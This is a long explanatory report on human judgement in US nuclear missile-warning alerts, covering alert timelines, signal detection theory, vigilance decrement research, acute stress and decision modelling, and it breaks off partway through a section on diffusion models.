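# Human judgement when a nuclear alert must be acted on: boredom, sudden stress and group pressure

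## How a missile alert reaches the people who must act on it

A missile-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that warns a country of incoming missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia keep theirs running day and night. When the machines detect something that resembles an attack, they produce an alert, and people must then judge whether it is true and decide what to do. Nearly every alert has a harmless cause. If people believe a false alert, they could start a nuclear war by mistake, but if they dismiss a true one, the country's leaders could be killed before they respond.

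Whether people can make that judgement well is partly a psychological question. Much depends on how long a person has waited for the alert, how many minutes remain when it comes, and who else is on the call. The American alert chain has the fullest public record, which comes from congressional investigators, released military instructions and the recollections of retired commanders.

### From the satellite to the president

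A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, and infrared sensors on satellites pick up the heat. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study of American launch authority, the satellites pass their data to ground stations, which send it at once to three headquarters: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), an official directive, assigns the satellites to a squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado and the ground radars to squadrons in Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and Alaska.

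Radars check satellite reports using a different physical method. Satellites detect heat, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself, so a natural heat source that looks like a rocket plume from orbit should not appear on radar. According to Knight-Boyle, radars first detect a land-based missile about ten minutes after launch. Space Operations Command's directive states that satellite reports alone cannot give unambiguous strategic warning, and a U.S. Space Force version of the text applies the same caution to radar data. According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article by an Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, nobody normally takes significant action until a second source confirms the first. The article allows an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source, which is presumably how a large surprise attack would first appear.

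Warning crews sit between the sensors and the commanders. A partly redacted Strategic Command instruction of 2011, examined by Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, divides their work into three tasks. The crews pick out an event from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare (detection), work out whether its course threatens the United States, its forces or its allies (discrimination), and pass the result to the command centres (notification). Crews at NORAD and Strategic Command also attach a level of confidence to the report. Blair (2020), a missile launch officer in the 1970s and later an analyst of nuclear command, gives the levels in *Loose cannons* as none, medium and high.

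If the data point to a threat or are ambiguous, the command posts assess them together in a telephone warning conference. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described three levels of conference in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At a missile display conference, the duty officers of the four main command posts compare what they see. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders take first steps to protect their forces. The president joins at the last level, the missile attack conference. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 over possible threats to North America. The senators listed four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980, two of them over false data from NORAD's own equipment, and no missile attack conferences.

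Retired officials describe a similar sequence today. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the call starts with advisers and then adds more senior people. In a massive surprise attack, though, the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately, so the alert with the most at stake would pass through the fewest people.

Once the president is on the line, a one-star general or colonel from the Pentagon command centre explains the threat and the available responses. The president may ask other advisers to speak, but some may not reach a telephone in time. The president can order a launch without anyone's consent. Command centre staff then check the president's identity with a code card, turn the order into a coded message of about 150 characters and broadcast it to the launch crews. Knight-Boyle estimates that the command centre's work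 takes one minute. The first land-based missiles could leave two minutes after the crews receive the message, and nobody can recall them.

### Launch on warning and the deadline

A president has to decide within minutes only if the country is to launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. American officials also use the term "launch under attack". A president could instead let the warheads land after their half-hour flight and respond with whatever survived, above all the missiles on submarines.

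The idea of firing missiles on warning of an attack is almost as old as the long-range missile. In 1959 the science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that sensors able to see a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before the Soviet ones destroyed them, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents. The first early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice. Blair dates a workable version of the idea to the early 1970s, when satellites began to detect launches within a minute of lift-off. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) says the United States adopted it in 1979.

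The appeal of launching before impact was that an enemy knows where missile silos are, and the command posts that would order a response may not survive the first explosions. Falcone and colleagues put the launch sequence at five minutes or more, which leaves at most 25 minutes of an incoming missile's 30-minute flight for everything else. A 1975 RAND report, among the papers released by the National Security Archive (2019), had American land-based missiles reaching high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Strategists dispute whether the option is worth having, but as long as presidents keep it, everyone below them has to work within these time limits.

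Blair, an analyst, published an unofficial minute-by-minute estimate of how long each step of the response to a Russian attack with land-based missiles would take. The last column of the table below applies his working times to a missile with a 15-minute flight from a submarine off the coast. Those figures are simple arithmetic and assume that crews would work no faster than in the land-based case.

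| Who acts | Task | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning crews | Assess the satellite data and report their confidence | Minutes 1–4 | Minutes 1–4 |
| Commanders and duty officers | Notify the president and gather advisers | Minutes 4–9 | Minutes 4–10, shared with the next two rows |
| Briefing officer | Explain the threat and the options | Minutes 9–10 | Shared |
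| President | Decide | Minutes 10–17 | Shared |
| Pentagon command centre | Confirm identity, prepare and send the order | Minutes 17–20 | Minutes 10–13 |
| Launch crews | Authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | Minutes 20–22 | Minutes 13–15 |
| First missiles leave | | Minute 22 | Minute 15, as the first warhead lands |

The warning crews have about three minutes and the briefing officer has one. Blair allows the president roughly six. In his timeline, radar, the second kind of evidence, confirms the attack between minutes 10 and 15, so the president may already be weighing a response by then. A launch from a nearby submarine leaves about six minutes for notification, briefing and decision combined. If the missile's flight lasts only ten minutes, one minute remains, and Blair concludes that such short flights could rule out launch on warning.

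Few of these numbers are official. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes. For submarine missiles, their public report gives only the word "short", and the range of 10 to 15 minutes comes from Blair. Knight-Boyle cites experts who say the president would have less than ten minutes from notification. Ronald Reagan wrote of six minutes in his memoirs, which gives some support to Blair's figure, though Reagan may have been repeating what his briefers told him.

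Much less is public about the Russian chain. Blair notes that the Soviet Union acquired a comparable capability in the early 1980s, roughly a decade after the United States. Long-range missiles take about the same time to fly in either direction, but Russia may divide that time among its officers differently from the United States.

### Watching, judging and deciding

The chain contains three quite different jobs. The squadrons at the satellite consoles and radars watch all the time, in shifts. On an uneventful shift at Buckley, according to figures that Hayes cites, the crew sees between six and 20 missile launches. Crew members see attacks on the United States only in practice simulations, and they spend the rest of their service classifying launches that do not threaten the country.

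The crew on duty and the officers on the conference call judge alerts together, but only intermittently. By the senators' figures, there were more than four display conferences a day on average in 1979, but only about one every five days concerned a possible threat to North America. Conferences about possible threats were about twice as frequent in the first half of 1980. No comparable count is public for recent years. The crew and officers must reach each judgement within minutes, and the crew then goes back to watching.

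Only the president can decide how to respond. The president would have a few minutes to do so, but will most likely never have to. Blair recalls that a launch officer, who has almost no discretion, would go through hundreds of mock launches in a few years of duty. In exercises a stand-in often plays the president, so the president, who has the most discretion, may have rehearsed least.

### Four outcomes and two ways to err

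Judging an alert has four possible outcomes, two correct and two wrong. Each has a name in signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

| | Watcher answers "attack" | Watcher answers "no attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | Hit | Miss |
| No attack | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The terms also apply to the whole system. A false alarm is an alert with no attack behind it, and a miss is an attack that raises no alert or whose alert people dismiss. Falcone and colleagues use a similar scheme for the president, pairing a real or false warning with a decision to launch or hold back. The terms fit that decision less closely, because a president who fully believes an alert may still choose to wait.

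Two separate quantities lie behind the errors. Sensitivity is how well the watcher tells signal from noise. Psychologists measure it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the watcher reports as signals, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, and 90% has a z of 1.28. A watcher who merely guesses has a d′ of zero. The criterion is how much evidence the watcher needs before saying "signal".

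Suppose a crew works through 100 simulated attacks and 100 harmless events. It reports 90 of the attacks and wrongly reports 10 of the harmless events, so its d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. The commander then complains about the false alarms, and the crew starts to demand more evidence. Now it wrongly reports only one harmless event, but it also catches only 61 of the attacks. Its d′ is 0.28 − (−2.33), or 2.61, so it tells attacks from harmless events about as well as before. The crew has moved its criterion, which gives it nine fewer false alarms but 29 more misses. To keep its 90 hits with only one false alarm, it would need a d′ of about 3.6, which would take better evidence or better skill.

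Radar confirmation can raise the warning system's sensitivity, because it adds independent evidence. The criterion is a matter of policy, and Hayes found two policies in the 2011 instruction. Commanders in a theatre of war, who face missiles with very short flight times, want the fastest possible report and accept more false reports in return. Strategic warning, on which a nuclear decision might rest, leaves little room for error. The instruction treats the rate of false reports as adjustable but never as zero. Hart and Goldwater described the same trade-off when they wrote that the detectors must be "sensitive" enough to miss no launch without flooding the system with irrelevant data. In signal detection terms, "sensitive" here refers to a lenient criterion. The probability that a given alert is true depends on sensitivity, the criterion and the base rate, which is how often real attacks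 occur.

### People in the loop

Hart and Goldwater were reassured that trained people evaluate the data at every step and that only they can direct any action. This arrangement, in which a machine's output has no effect until a person approves it, is usually called a human in the loop. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses the term supervised autonomy for a different arrangement, in which the machine carries out the task by itself while a person watches. The American chain has humans in the loop at several points, from the warning crew to the launch officers. But this means only that a person must approve the action, not that they have the time or knowledge to refuse. Blair, who practised launch on warning until he could do it by heart, thinks the procedure turns people into something close to automatons.

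Boredom, acute stress and conformity all threaten the quality of that approval. After months without an attack, boredom may weaken a crew's attention, so that they respond late or overlook a signal. Acute stress, the short, strong bodily and mental reaction to a sudden threat, sets in when the alarm sounds and the crew has three minutes to report. Conformity, in which people change their stated judgement to match that of others, is a danger on the conference call, where officers of unequal rank hear one another's opinions. If the later speakers simply follow the first, the agreement of four command posts may reflect little more than one independent opinion.

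## Keeping watch when almost nothing happens

Psychologists define vigilance as the ability to stay attentive over a long period to catch an occasional signal. Their best-known finding, the vigilance decrement, is that people detect fewer signals or respond to them more slowly as a watch goes on. This seems relevant to missile-warning crews, since the signal that matters most to them has never come. However, nobody has published a vigilance experiment on a missile-warning crew at its real consoles, so any conclusion about these crews has to come from studies of other people who keep watch, whose situation differs from theirs in several ways.

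### Radar watches and the clock test

The research began in the Second World War, when British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers had long training and strong motives to do well, according to Warm (1993), in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind. Yet the longer they watched, the more submarine echoes they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the practical aim was to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators.

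Mackworth simulated a radar screen with a device that resembled a clock. Its six-inch pointer moved round in regular steps, and the watcher had to report when it occasionally jumped a double step. Although the task was simple, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session.

Many later experiments produced a similar curve. Warm reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. One experimenter found that when people had to watch three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. In a 1989 American experiment, soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours and fired a simulated rifle at pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. As time passed, they took longer to spot the targets, and their mood went from vigour to fatigue.

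### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. False alarms help to show which, because a stricter criterion reduces both hits and false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity reduces hits without the same drop in false alarms.

In most vigilance experiments, false alarms fall over time. Warm concludes that the decrement often involves no loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, where the signals are faint, events follow one another quickly, or the watcher has to compare each event with a standard held in memory. For example, a watcher has to rely on memory to judge whether a flash is brighter than usual, but not to judge which of two flashes on the screen is brighter. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman did much of the work on event rate and memory.

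Signal detection theory also explains why a sensible person would tighten the criterion. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, gives the formula for the best criterion, β:

β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)]

The watcher should say "signal" only when the evidence is at least β times as likely with a signal present as with noise alone. P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities of noise and of a signal. V(CR) and V(H) are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C(FA) and C(M) are the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

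If one event in 20 is a signal and both kinds of error matter equally, the best β is 19. A newcomer who expects signals half the time will start with a β of 1 and raise it as the real rate becomes clear. The number of hits will fall as a result, and an observer who sees only that fall will call it a failure of attention, although the newcomer has just learned how rare signals are.

In missile warning, if one event in a million were an attack, the formula would set β at about a million, and almost no evidence would be strong enough to justify an alarm. For β to be 1, missing an attack would have to matter a million times as much as raising a false alarm. Nobody can measure either quantity, so a crew has to base its criterion more on instructions and training than on experience.

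Gawron also describes the vicious circle hypothesis, which explains how a watcher might become too cautious about reporting signals. A cautious watcher misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still. Laboratory watchers see some unmistakable signals that could correct this estimate, but a missile crew sees attacks only in simulations.

### Competing explanations

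Even if the criterion accounts for much of the decrement, slower responses and losses of sensitivity still need explaining. The oldest explanation is understimulation, meaning that the nervous system slackens because too little happens. Gawron lists several findings in its favour. Watchers with lower physiological arousal detect fewer signals, and caffeine, nicotine and loud noise reduce the decrement. People also watched better under threat of an electric shock. However, newly trained operators show a larger decrement than experienced ones, even though they seem more aroused and motivated.

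Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, a report for the U.S. Air Force, tested whether a busier display would keep people alert. Adams's group raised the signal rate from one every five minutes to one a minute, put 36 aircraft on the screen instead of six, and spread the displays out so that watchers had to keep turning their heads. None of these changes affected the decrement, which suggests that understimulation does not fully explain it. Requiring people to make a decision about each signal did prevent the decrement, as discussed with the counter-evidence below.

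Warm and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that watching is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. Their best evidence is people's feelings and physical reactions. Stress hormones rise during a dull three-hour watch, as they do during a hectic task. On a standard questionnaire about mental workload, watchers rate their task near the top of the scale, generally higher than people rate mental arithmetic. In one experiment, reported fatigue more than doubled over a 40-minute watch.

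In a third account, Ian Robertson and colleagues argued that repetition makes people "mindless", meaning that they stop directing effort at the task and their responses become routine. To encourage this state, the researchers reversed the usual procedure by having people press a key for every ordinary event and hold back only when a signal appeared. Absent-minded people did worse than others on this version.

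Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, compared the two procedures. They asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. An image of a part flashed up every three seconds, and one part in 20 was faulty. Half of the students pressed a key for faulty parts and half for good ones. If pressing for good parts made people mindless, those students should have found the work less demanding.

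The two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, far above those of students who sorted playing cards. Both groups also worried more about their performance after the task than before it. Detection fell over time in both groups, though less among those who pressed for good parts. Grier and colleagues took these results as support for the idea that detection falls because mental resources are depleted.

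The ratings count against the idea that watchers simply stop trying. They are weaker evidence that a resource has run out, because repeatedly dragging attention back to a task may itself be exhausting. Both groups also scored below the norm on task engagement, a measure of energy, motivation and concentration, as one would expect if their attention were drifting. Warm helped to create the resource theory, took part in this experiment and wrote the review that favours the theory, so the evidence for it is less independent than the number of citations suggests.

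The dispute matters for a missile crew because each explanation calls for a different remedy. The crew needs rest and clearer displays if keeping watch drains their mental resources, but more to do if they are understimulated or their minds wander.

### An air-defence task with almost no decrement

Adams's experiments are the strongest counter-evidence, and they resemble a warning post more closely than Mackworth's clock does. In most of them, people watched a simulated air-defence screen for three hours. Each aircraft carried a letter G, which occasionally changed to an F for 20 seconds. In the first experiment, people caught at least 96% of the changes under every condition, and the rate did not fall over time.

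Response times did slow during a session, but across nine experiments the average slowing was almost always less than a second. One group came back on nine consecutive days, and the slowing did not build up from day to day. When people had to decide where the aircraft was on the screen and whether its number was odd or even, they did not slow down at all. A second experiment and another researcher confirmed this. Adams concluded that the decline in performance probably mattered little in practice for most such systems.

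Warm's later review is less favourable about this work. Warm agrees that detection declined little or not at all over time, but calls its overall level "far from perfect", which is hard to reconcile with Adams's own figures of 96 to 98%. Warm also cites Michel Loeb and colleagues, who found that extra mental demands help only while they remain rather low, and that higher demands bring the decline back.

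Adams's result has limits. Signals stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, long enough for a distracted person to return to them, so the experiments could not reveal short lapses. Not every mental task kept people alert, since remembering a running list of numbers had no such effect. The watchers were also slower to notice changes in an aircraft far from the others, and the difference grew as the session went on. They had apparently learned where to look and were neglecting the rest of the screen.

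Losses are large when the signals in a simple task are brief and faint, and small when signals last and call for a decision, so the results conflict less than they seem to. A missile-warning crew's ordinary work, as described in the official instruction that Hayes analysed, is mostly of the second kind. The crew has to classify each launch, so a shift of six to 20 launches requires regular decisions.

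### When the machine sounds the alarm

Laboratory experiments differ most from warning centres in how often signals appear. Grier and colleagues note that 2 to 5% of events in a typical experiment are signals. Adams's watchers had one every minute or every five minutes. Missile crews have never seen a real attack on the United States. Experiments show that people detect rarer signals less often and more slowly, but none comes close to testing a signal that never arrives in an entire career, so their results cannot be extrapolated to these crews.

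However, computers help the crew detect an attack by processing the sensor data and raising an alert. An alarm that persists until somebody responds is very hard to miss, so Mackworth's problem of a faint blip that vanishes before the watcher notices it hardly arises for the main signal.

Warm, citing Parasuraman, points out that instruments may do the detecting in an automated system, but the problems of vigilance return when the instruments malfunction. A sensor could lose part of its view without setting off an alarm, or software could discard a real launch as noise. The crew would then have to notice that something was missing from a display that looked normal. Such failures may be even rarer than alerts.

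Supervising automation can also tire people when the work is light. In one simulation, 131 psychology students each spent two hours supervising four drones and confirming or rejecting a computer's recommendations of which tanks to strike. The computer was right 60% of the time for some students and about 87% of the time for the others. With the less reliable computer, the students' accuracy held steady for about 45 minutes, declined for an hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The decline was smaller with the more reliable computer.

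The students had rated their workload as fairly low, so it is unlikely to have exhausted them. They could see from the map that the session was about to end, and their late recovery suggests that their motivation had slipped earlier. More surprisingly, they relied on the computer less as they tired. Bored supervisors therefore do not always fall into automation bias, the error of accepting whatever the machine recommends.

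A quiet period may also affect how well people perform after it ends. Warm describes an experiment in which events on the display suddenly became much more frequent. People who had been watching at the slow rate then detected fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate throughout. An alert would change a warning crew's work in much the same way. People coped normally, however, when a second task was added or the signals became fainter. Warm found very little research on these transitions, although for a missile crew the transition matters more than the hours before it.

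### Boredom in the nuclear forces

In *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, the economist Lloyd Dumas (2001) compares nuclear duty to a transatlantic flight, on which a pilot could sleep for hours without causing trouble. The lapse matters only if something goes wrong during it. Nobody can know when that will be, so Dumas concludes that every failure of reliability is serious, however short.

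If a crew member is unfit for duty 5% of the time, they have a one-in-20 chance of being unfit when an alert comes at a random moment. Years of uneventful service don't lower that chance. An alarm will regain the attention of someone who was daydreaming, but it can't sober up a drunk officer or make up for a night's lost sleep, so drunkenness and lack of sleep deserve more concern than a wandering mind.

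Dumas reports that from 1975 to 1990 the American military permanently removed almost 20,000 people from nuclear duty for drug abuse, or more than 1,200 a year, and almost 7,000 for alcohol abuse. These figures are the firmest evidence in the article because they come from the Defense Department's annual reports. Dumas does not say how many people held nuclear posts in those years, so the article does not provide a rate of removal. The figures cover everyone on nuclear duty, not just warning crews. They also include only the cases the military caught, so a high count may partly reflect strict screening.

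It is less certain whether boredom caused the drug use. Dumas cites interviews in which American veterans of Vietnam often gave boredom as their main reason for taking drugs. A helmsman on the aircraft carrier *Independence* claimed he took LSD almost every day on duty because he could not get through eight hours of boredom without it. At an army depot that stored nerve gas, guards reportedly held drag races and played marathon card games. On one night shift, arsonists burned down an old railway station inside the depot while guards played poker. These stories come from journalists and the people involved, and none concerns a missile-warning crew.

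A more recent case involves the launch crews, who would receive the order to fire. In mid-January 2014 the U.S. Air Force announced that it had suspended 34 missile launch officers accused of cheating on tests of how well they knew their weapons. By the end of the month the number had risen to 92. An inquiry into drug use had uncovered the cheating. An opinion article on the news site Common Dreams blamed complacency and boredom, pointing out that the officers' job was to refrain from the one thing they had trained to do. That is plausible, but the article gives no evidence to distinguish boredom from other motives, such as fear that a poor score would harm a career. The scandal does show that test scores can overstate what the people on duty know.

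Long routine also has an effect that is less visible than misconduct. People can act correctly out of habit while their minds are elsewhere, but only until the situation changes. Dumas describes a British fighter pilot who forgot he was carrying live missiles during an exercise over West Germany in the 1980s. He followed the routine of eight years of training flights and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. Missile-warning crews practise with simulated attacks, so they could respond to a real event as if it were another drill.

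### What helps

Some of the best evidence concerns sleep. Warm cites an experiment with a simulated radar in which people detected every target after six hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours. Even one sleepless night makes people less able to tell signals from noise, which is a deeper problem than being more reluctant to report a signal. The effect is greatest in the early morning. People also do worse when they sleep their usual eight hours but several hours earlier or later than normal. This is a reason not to rotate crews frequently between day and night shifts, and Dumas warns that such rotation could cancel the benefit of easier schedules. People recover fairly quickly. Those who had been awake for 40 hours were back to normal after four hours of sleep, and those who had been awake for 64 hours needed eight.

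Good evidence supports shorter turns at the screen for simple tasks. Mackworth found that breaks and shorter watches kept detection up, and the researchers who ran the foxhole experiment recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour. Since most of the decline in detection appears within about half an hour, a turn would have to be much shorter than that to avoid it altogether. Adams's results suggest that crews gain much less from shorter turns when signals persist and they have real decisions to make. Swapping places still has little downside if a crew has several members.

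Dumas would go further and make the job itself more varied, with stimulating things to do in the breaks, though he does not test this. The nearest experimental support is Adams's finding that having to judge each signal kept people from slowing down, while extra objects on the screen did not help. A crew that has to work out what each launch was may therefore stay more alert than one that only acknowledges the computer's answer, even if the computer is usually right.

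Feedback has a better experimental record. Adams trained one group for two sessions, telling people after every response how it compared with their own best average so far. They then worked two sessions without feedback and still responded faster than people who had never received it. A third group heard only the number of the aircraft that had changed and did not improve, so the first group's gain came from the content of the feedback rather than from the interruption. Warm reports further studies with similar results. Commanders cannot give a crew feedback on real attacks, but they can tell it whether it identified a test launch or a satellite launch correctly, and how quickly.

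Long practice may work even better. In an experiment by Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider, people practised over several hundred trials until they recognised the signals automatically, and their detection then stayed stable throughout the watch. This should suit signals that always look alike, but an attack designed to surprise its victim may not look like the signals people practised on.

Adding artificial signals to a quiet watch is harder to justify. It would make signals less rare and keep the watcher's memory of them fresh. Gawron lists artificial signals among the possible remedies but compares them to crying wolf, because they can mislead operators about the state of the system. Experiments have had mixed results. Operators of a traffic-monitoring system performed better with high rates of both hits and false alarms, but people watching a simulated radar took much longer to detect real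 signals when irrelevant ones appeared among them. In missile warning, somebody might also mistake a test signal for an attack. Crews can practise on a separate simulator without that risk, but then they know it is practice.

Researchers disagree even about how often signals should appear in training. Gawron reports that new operators' performance declines less during a watch if signals were rare in their training. Warm cites several studies in which people did better after training with frequent signals. Both could be true if training with frequent signals leads to better detection at first and a steeper decline afterwards. Missile crews get signals more often in training than they will on any real watch, and it is unclear whether this helps or harms them.

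Several command posts in the American system look at the same data, but adding a second watcher does not always help. Warm found that some teams did better than single watchers, others did no better, and in at least one experiment teams did worse. People watched more carefully beside a colleague only if that colleague could see how well they were doing. Two people who each miss one signal in ten should together miss only one in 100 if their misses are independent, but two tired people at the same hour of the morning are likely to miss the same things.

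## The first minutes after the alarm

When an alert comes in, people who were classifying routine launches a moment earlier have about three minutes to tell their commanders how much they trust it. Acute stress and the deadline both affect how they use those minutes. Because researchers cannot ethically convince volunteers that a nuclear attack is under way, the evidence comes from milder laboratory stress, from pilots in simulators, and from official inquiries into two airliner shootdowns and a false missile alert.

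### From startle to cortisol

A sudden loud alarm first sets off the startle reflex. The eyes blink and the neck and shoulders tighten within a fraction of a second, before the person knows what the sound means. The reflex is soon over, but in older laboratory studies people did worse on mental tasks for up to about half a minute after a burst of noise.

People startle at a strong signal, whereas they are surprised when events do not match what they expected. A crew that hears the same tone in every drill may barely startle at it but still be badly surprised by what is on the screen.

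*Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* describes two hormonal responses that follow if people judge the event to be a threat. In the fast one, the sympathetic nervous system triggers the release of adrenaline and related hormones, and the heart speeds up within seconds. In the slow one, the hypothalamus in the brain signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol takes several minutes to rise and usually peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins. Together these changes weaken control by the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead that people use to plan and to hold information in mind.

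By Blair's timeline, the crew will have reported before their cortisol has risen much, and the president may have decided before cortisol peaks. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* found that a drug form of cortisol made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. This effect would matter a great deal to warning crews, who have to attach a level of confidence to every report, but probably not in the first three minutes. It is more of a concern in a long crisis, or when a second alert follows half an hour after the first.

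### Freezing

Freezing is a failure to act or decide in the moments after a threat appears. Most of the evidence for it is anecdotal. The psychologist John Leach collected accounts of shipwrecks, fires and air accidents, and estimated that about three-quarters of people are stunned and bewildered at first, while only 10 to 15% stay calm. He based these figures on impressions of this testimony, without counting cases. He thinks people freeze because inventing a new response takes many seconds, even when they are calm, whereas they can start a practised one almost at once. If he is right, a warning crew with a checklist should freeze less than a leader who has seldom rehearsed.

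Laboratory researchers use the word "freezing" for a milder reaction. Karin Roelofs and colleagues had volunteers stand on a platform that measured how much they swayed. When the volunteers looked at angry faces, they swayed less and their hearts slowed, much as happens in threatened animals. Later work suggests that this brief stillness sharpens perception and prepares the body to move, so it is poor evidence that people become unable to decide.

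Nobody is known to have frozen in the three cases described below. However, a crew that froze during a false alert would cause no disaster, so there would probably be no inquiry to record it.

### Narrowed attention

Narrowed attention has better experimental support. In 1971 Gershon Weltman and colleagues shut volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe it was simulating a dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never changed. The volunteers did just as well as people outside the chamber on a central visual task, but missed more of the lights that came on at the edge of their vision.

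Narrowed attention can help if the neglected information is irrelevant. It does harm when people focus on the wrong thing, and under stress they tend to focus on whatever seems most urgent. A warning crew could watch the track of an apparent incoming missile and miss a small indicator elsewhere on the console that shows a sensor is faulty.

### Answering before looking at the options

A third failure is settling on an answer too early. In one experiment, 101 students solved decision problems on a computer, some under stress they could control, some under stress they could not control, and some under no stress. Both stressed groups were more likely to answer before considering every option, and they moved between the options less systematically. How the students searched was correlated with whether they answered correctly.

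This experiment had no time limit, so a lack of time cannot explain why the stressed students stopped before looking at every option. A missile crew might therefore stop checking with a minute left, and a longer deadline would not fully solve the problem. However, the students were not experts and had nothing like a checklist to make them go through the options in order.

### How large the effects are

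In 2016, Grant Shields and colleagues pooled 51 laboratory experiments on acute stress. Stress lowered working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, by about 0.20 standard deviations. It lowered cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules, by about 0.30 standard deviations. These effects are small. With the larger effect, a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if stress made no difference.

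The same analysis suggested that stress makes people better at holding back a habitual response but worse at ignoring distractions. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that the analysis had put several tests in the wrong category, which could make the conclusion misleading. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research, which gave little support to Dang's alternative. Whether stress makes people more distractible therefore depends partly on what one thinks the tests measure. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a short-lived improvement, an exception to the finding on flexibility.

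Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 datasets on decisions under uncertainty, with 1,829 participants. Stress made decisions worse by 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where it was a bad strategy to chase rewards and take risks, and had almost no effect in other tasks. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* reports their two explanations. Stress may make immediate rewards more attractive, or it may lead people to decide without considering all the options, as the students did.

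A real alert may impair judgement more than the small effects found in laboratory experiments suggest. The usual laboratory stressors are giving a speech to unfriendly judges or holding a hand in ice water, both much milder than the prospect of nuclear war. Many experiments also test people only after the stressor has ended, when cortisol is high, so they provide little evidence about the first three minutes.

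Experiments on pilots in simulators more closely resemble an alarm on duty. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes an experiment in which 18 pilots dealt with a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When an event surprised them, they responded more slowly and followed the correct procedure less well. The experimenters took no physiological measurements, so they could not separate startle from surprise.

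In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots responded to sounds while handling emergencies in a simulator. The more strongly pilots startled, the longer they took to respond to the sounds. But the scenarios that startled pilots the most did not reliably slow them the most, apparently because the scenarios also differed in workload and in how much manual flying they required. Startle seems to take up attention for a while, but it is only one of several demands on a busy person.

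The results on surprise are the more worrying ones for missile crews, who know attacks only from drills. Pilots who have practised an emergency in a predictable form do worse when it comes unannounced.

### The inverted U

Textbooks often draw the effect of stress as an upside-down U, with performance rising with arousal up to a point and then falling. This would fit both halves of a warning crew's job, with too little arousal on a quiet watch and too much after the alarm.

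The curve goes back to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose a white passage over a black one, giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. When the passages were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks. When the difference was obvious, stronger shocks made them learn faster. The experiment used only a few mice at each shock level, and it measured how quickly they formed a habit, not how well they performed a task they already knew. Later psychologists redrew the curve with arousal in place of shock and performance in place of learning.

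The curve is also too easy to fit to any result. If stress improves performance, one can say that people started to the left of the peak, and if it harms performance, that they started to the right. The theory can be tested only if someone measures arousal independently and states in advance where the peak lies. Arousal is also not a single quantity, since startle, fear and the effects of too much coffee differ in kind as well as degree. A commander cannot use the curve to decide how much stress is right for a crew.

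### Deciding fast without stress

A deadline can cause mistakes even in someone who feels perfectly calm. Psychologists describe this with the diffusion model of choice, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "attack" and "no attack". The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer, and the noise, s, is how much it fluctuates. Each boundary lies at a distance a from the starting point. If the person starts midway between them,

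probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

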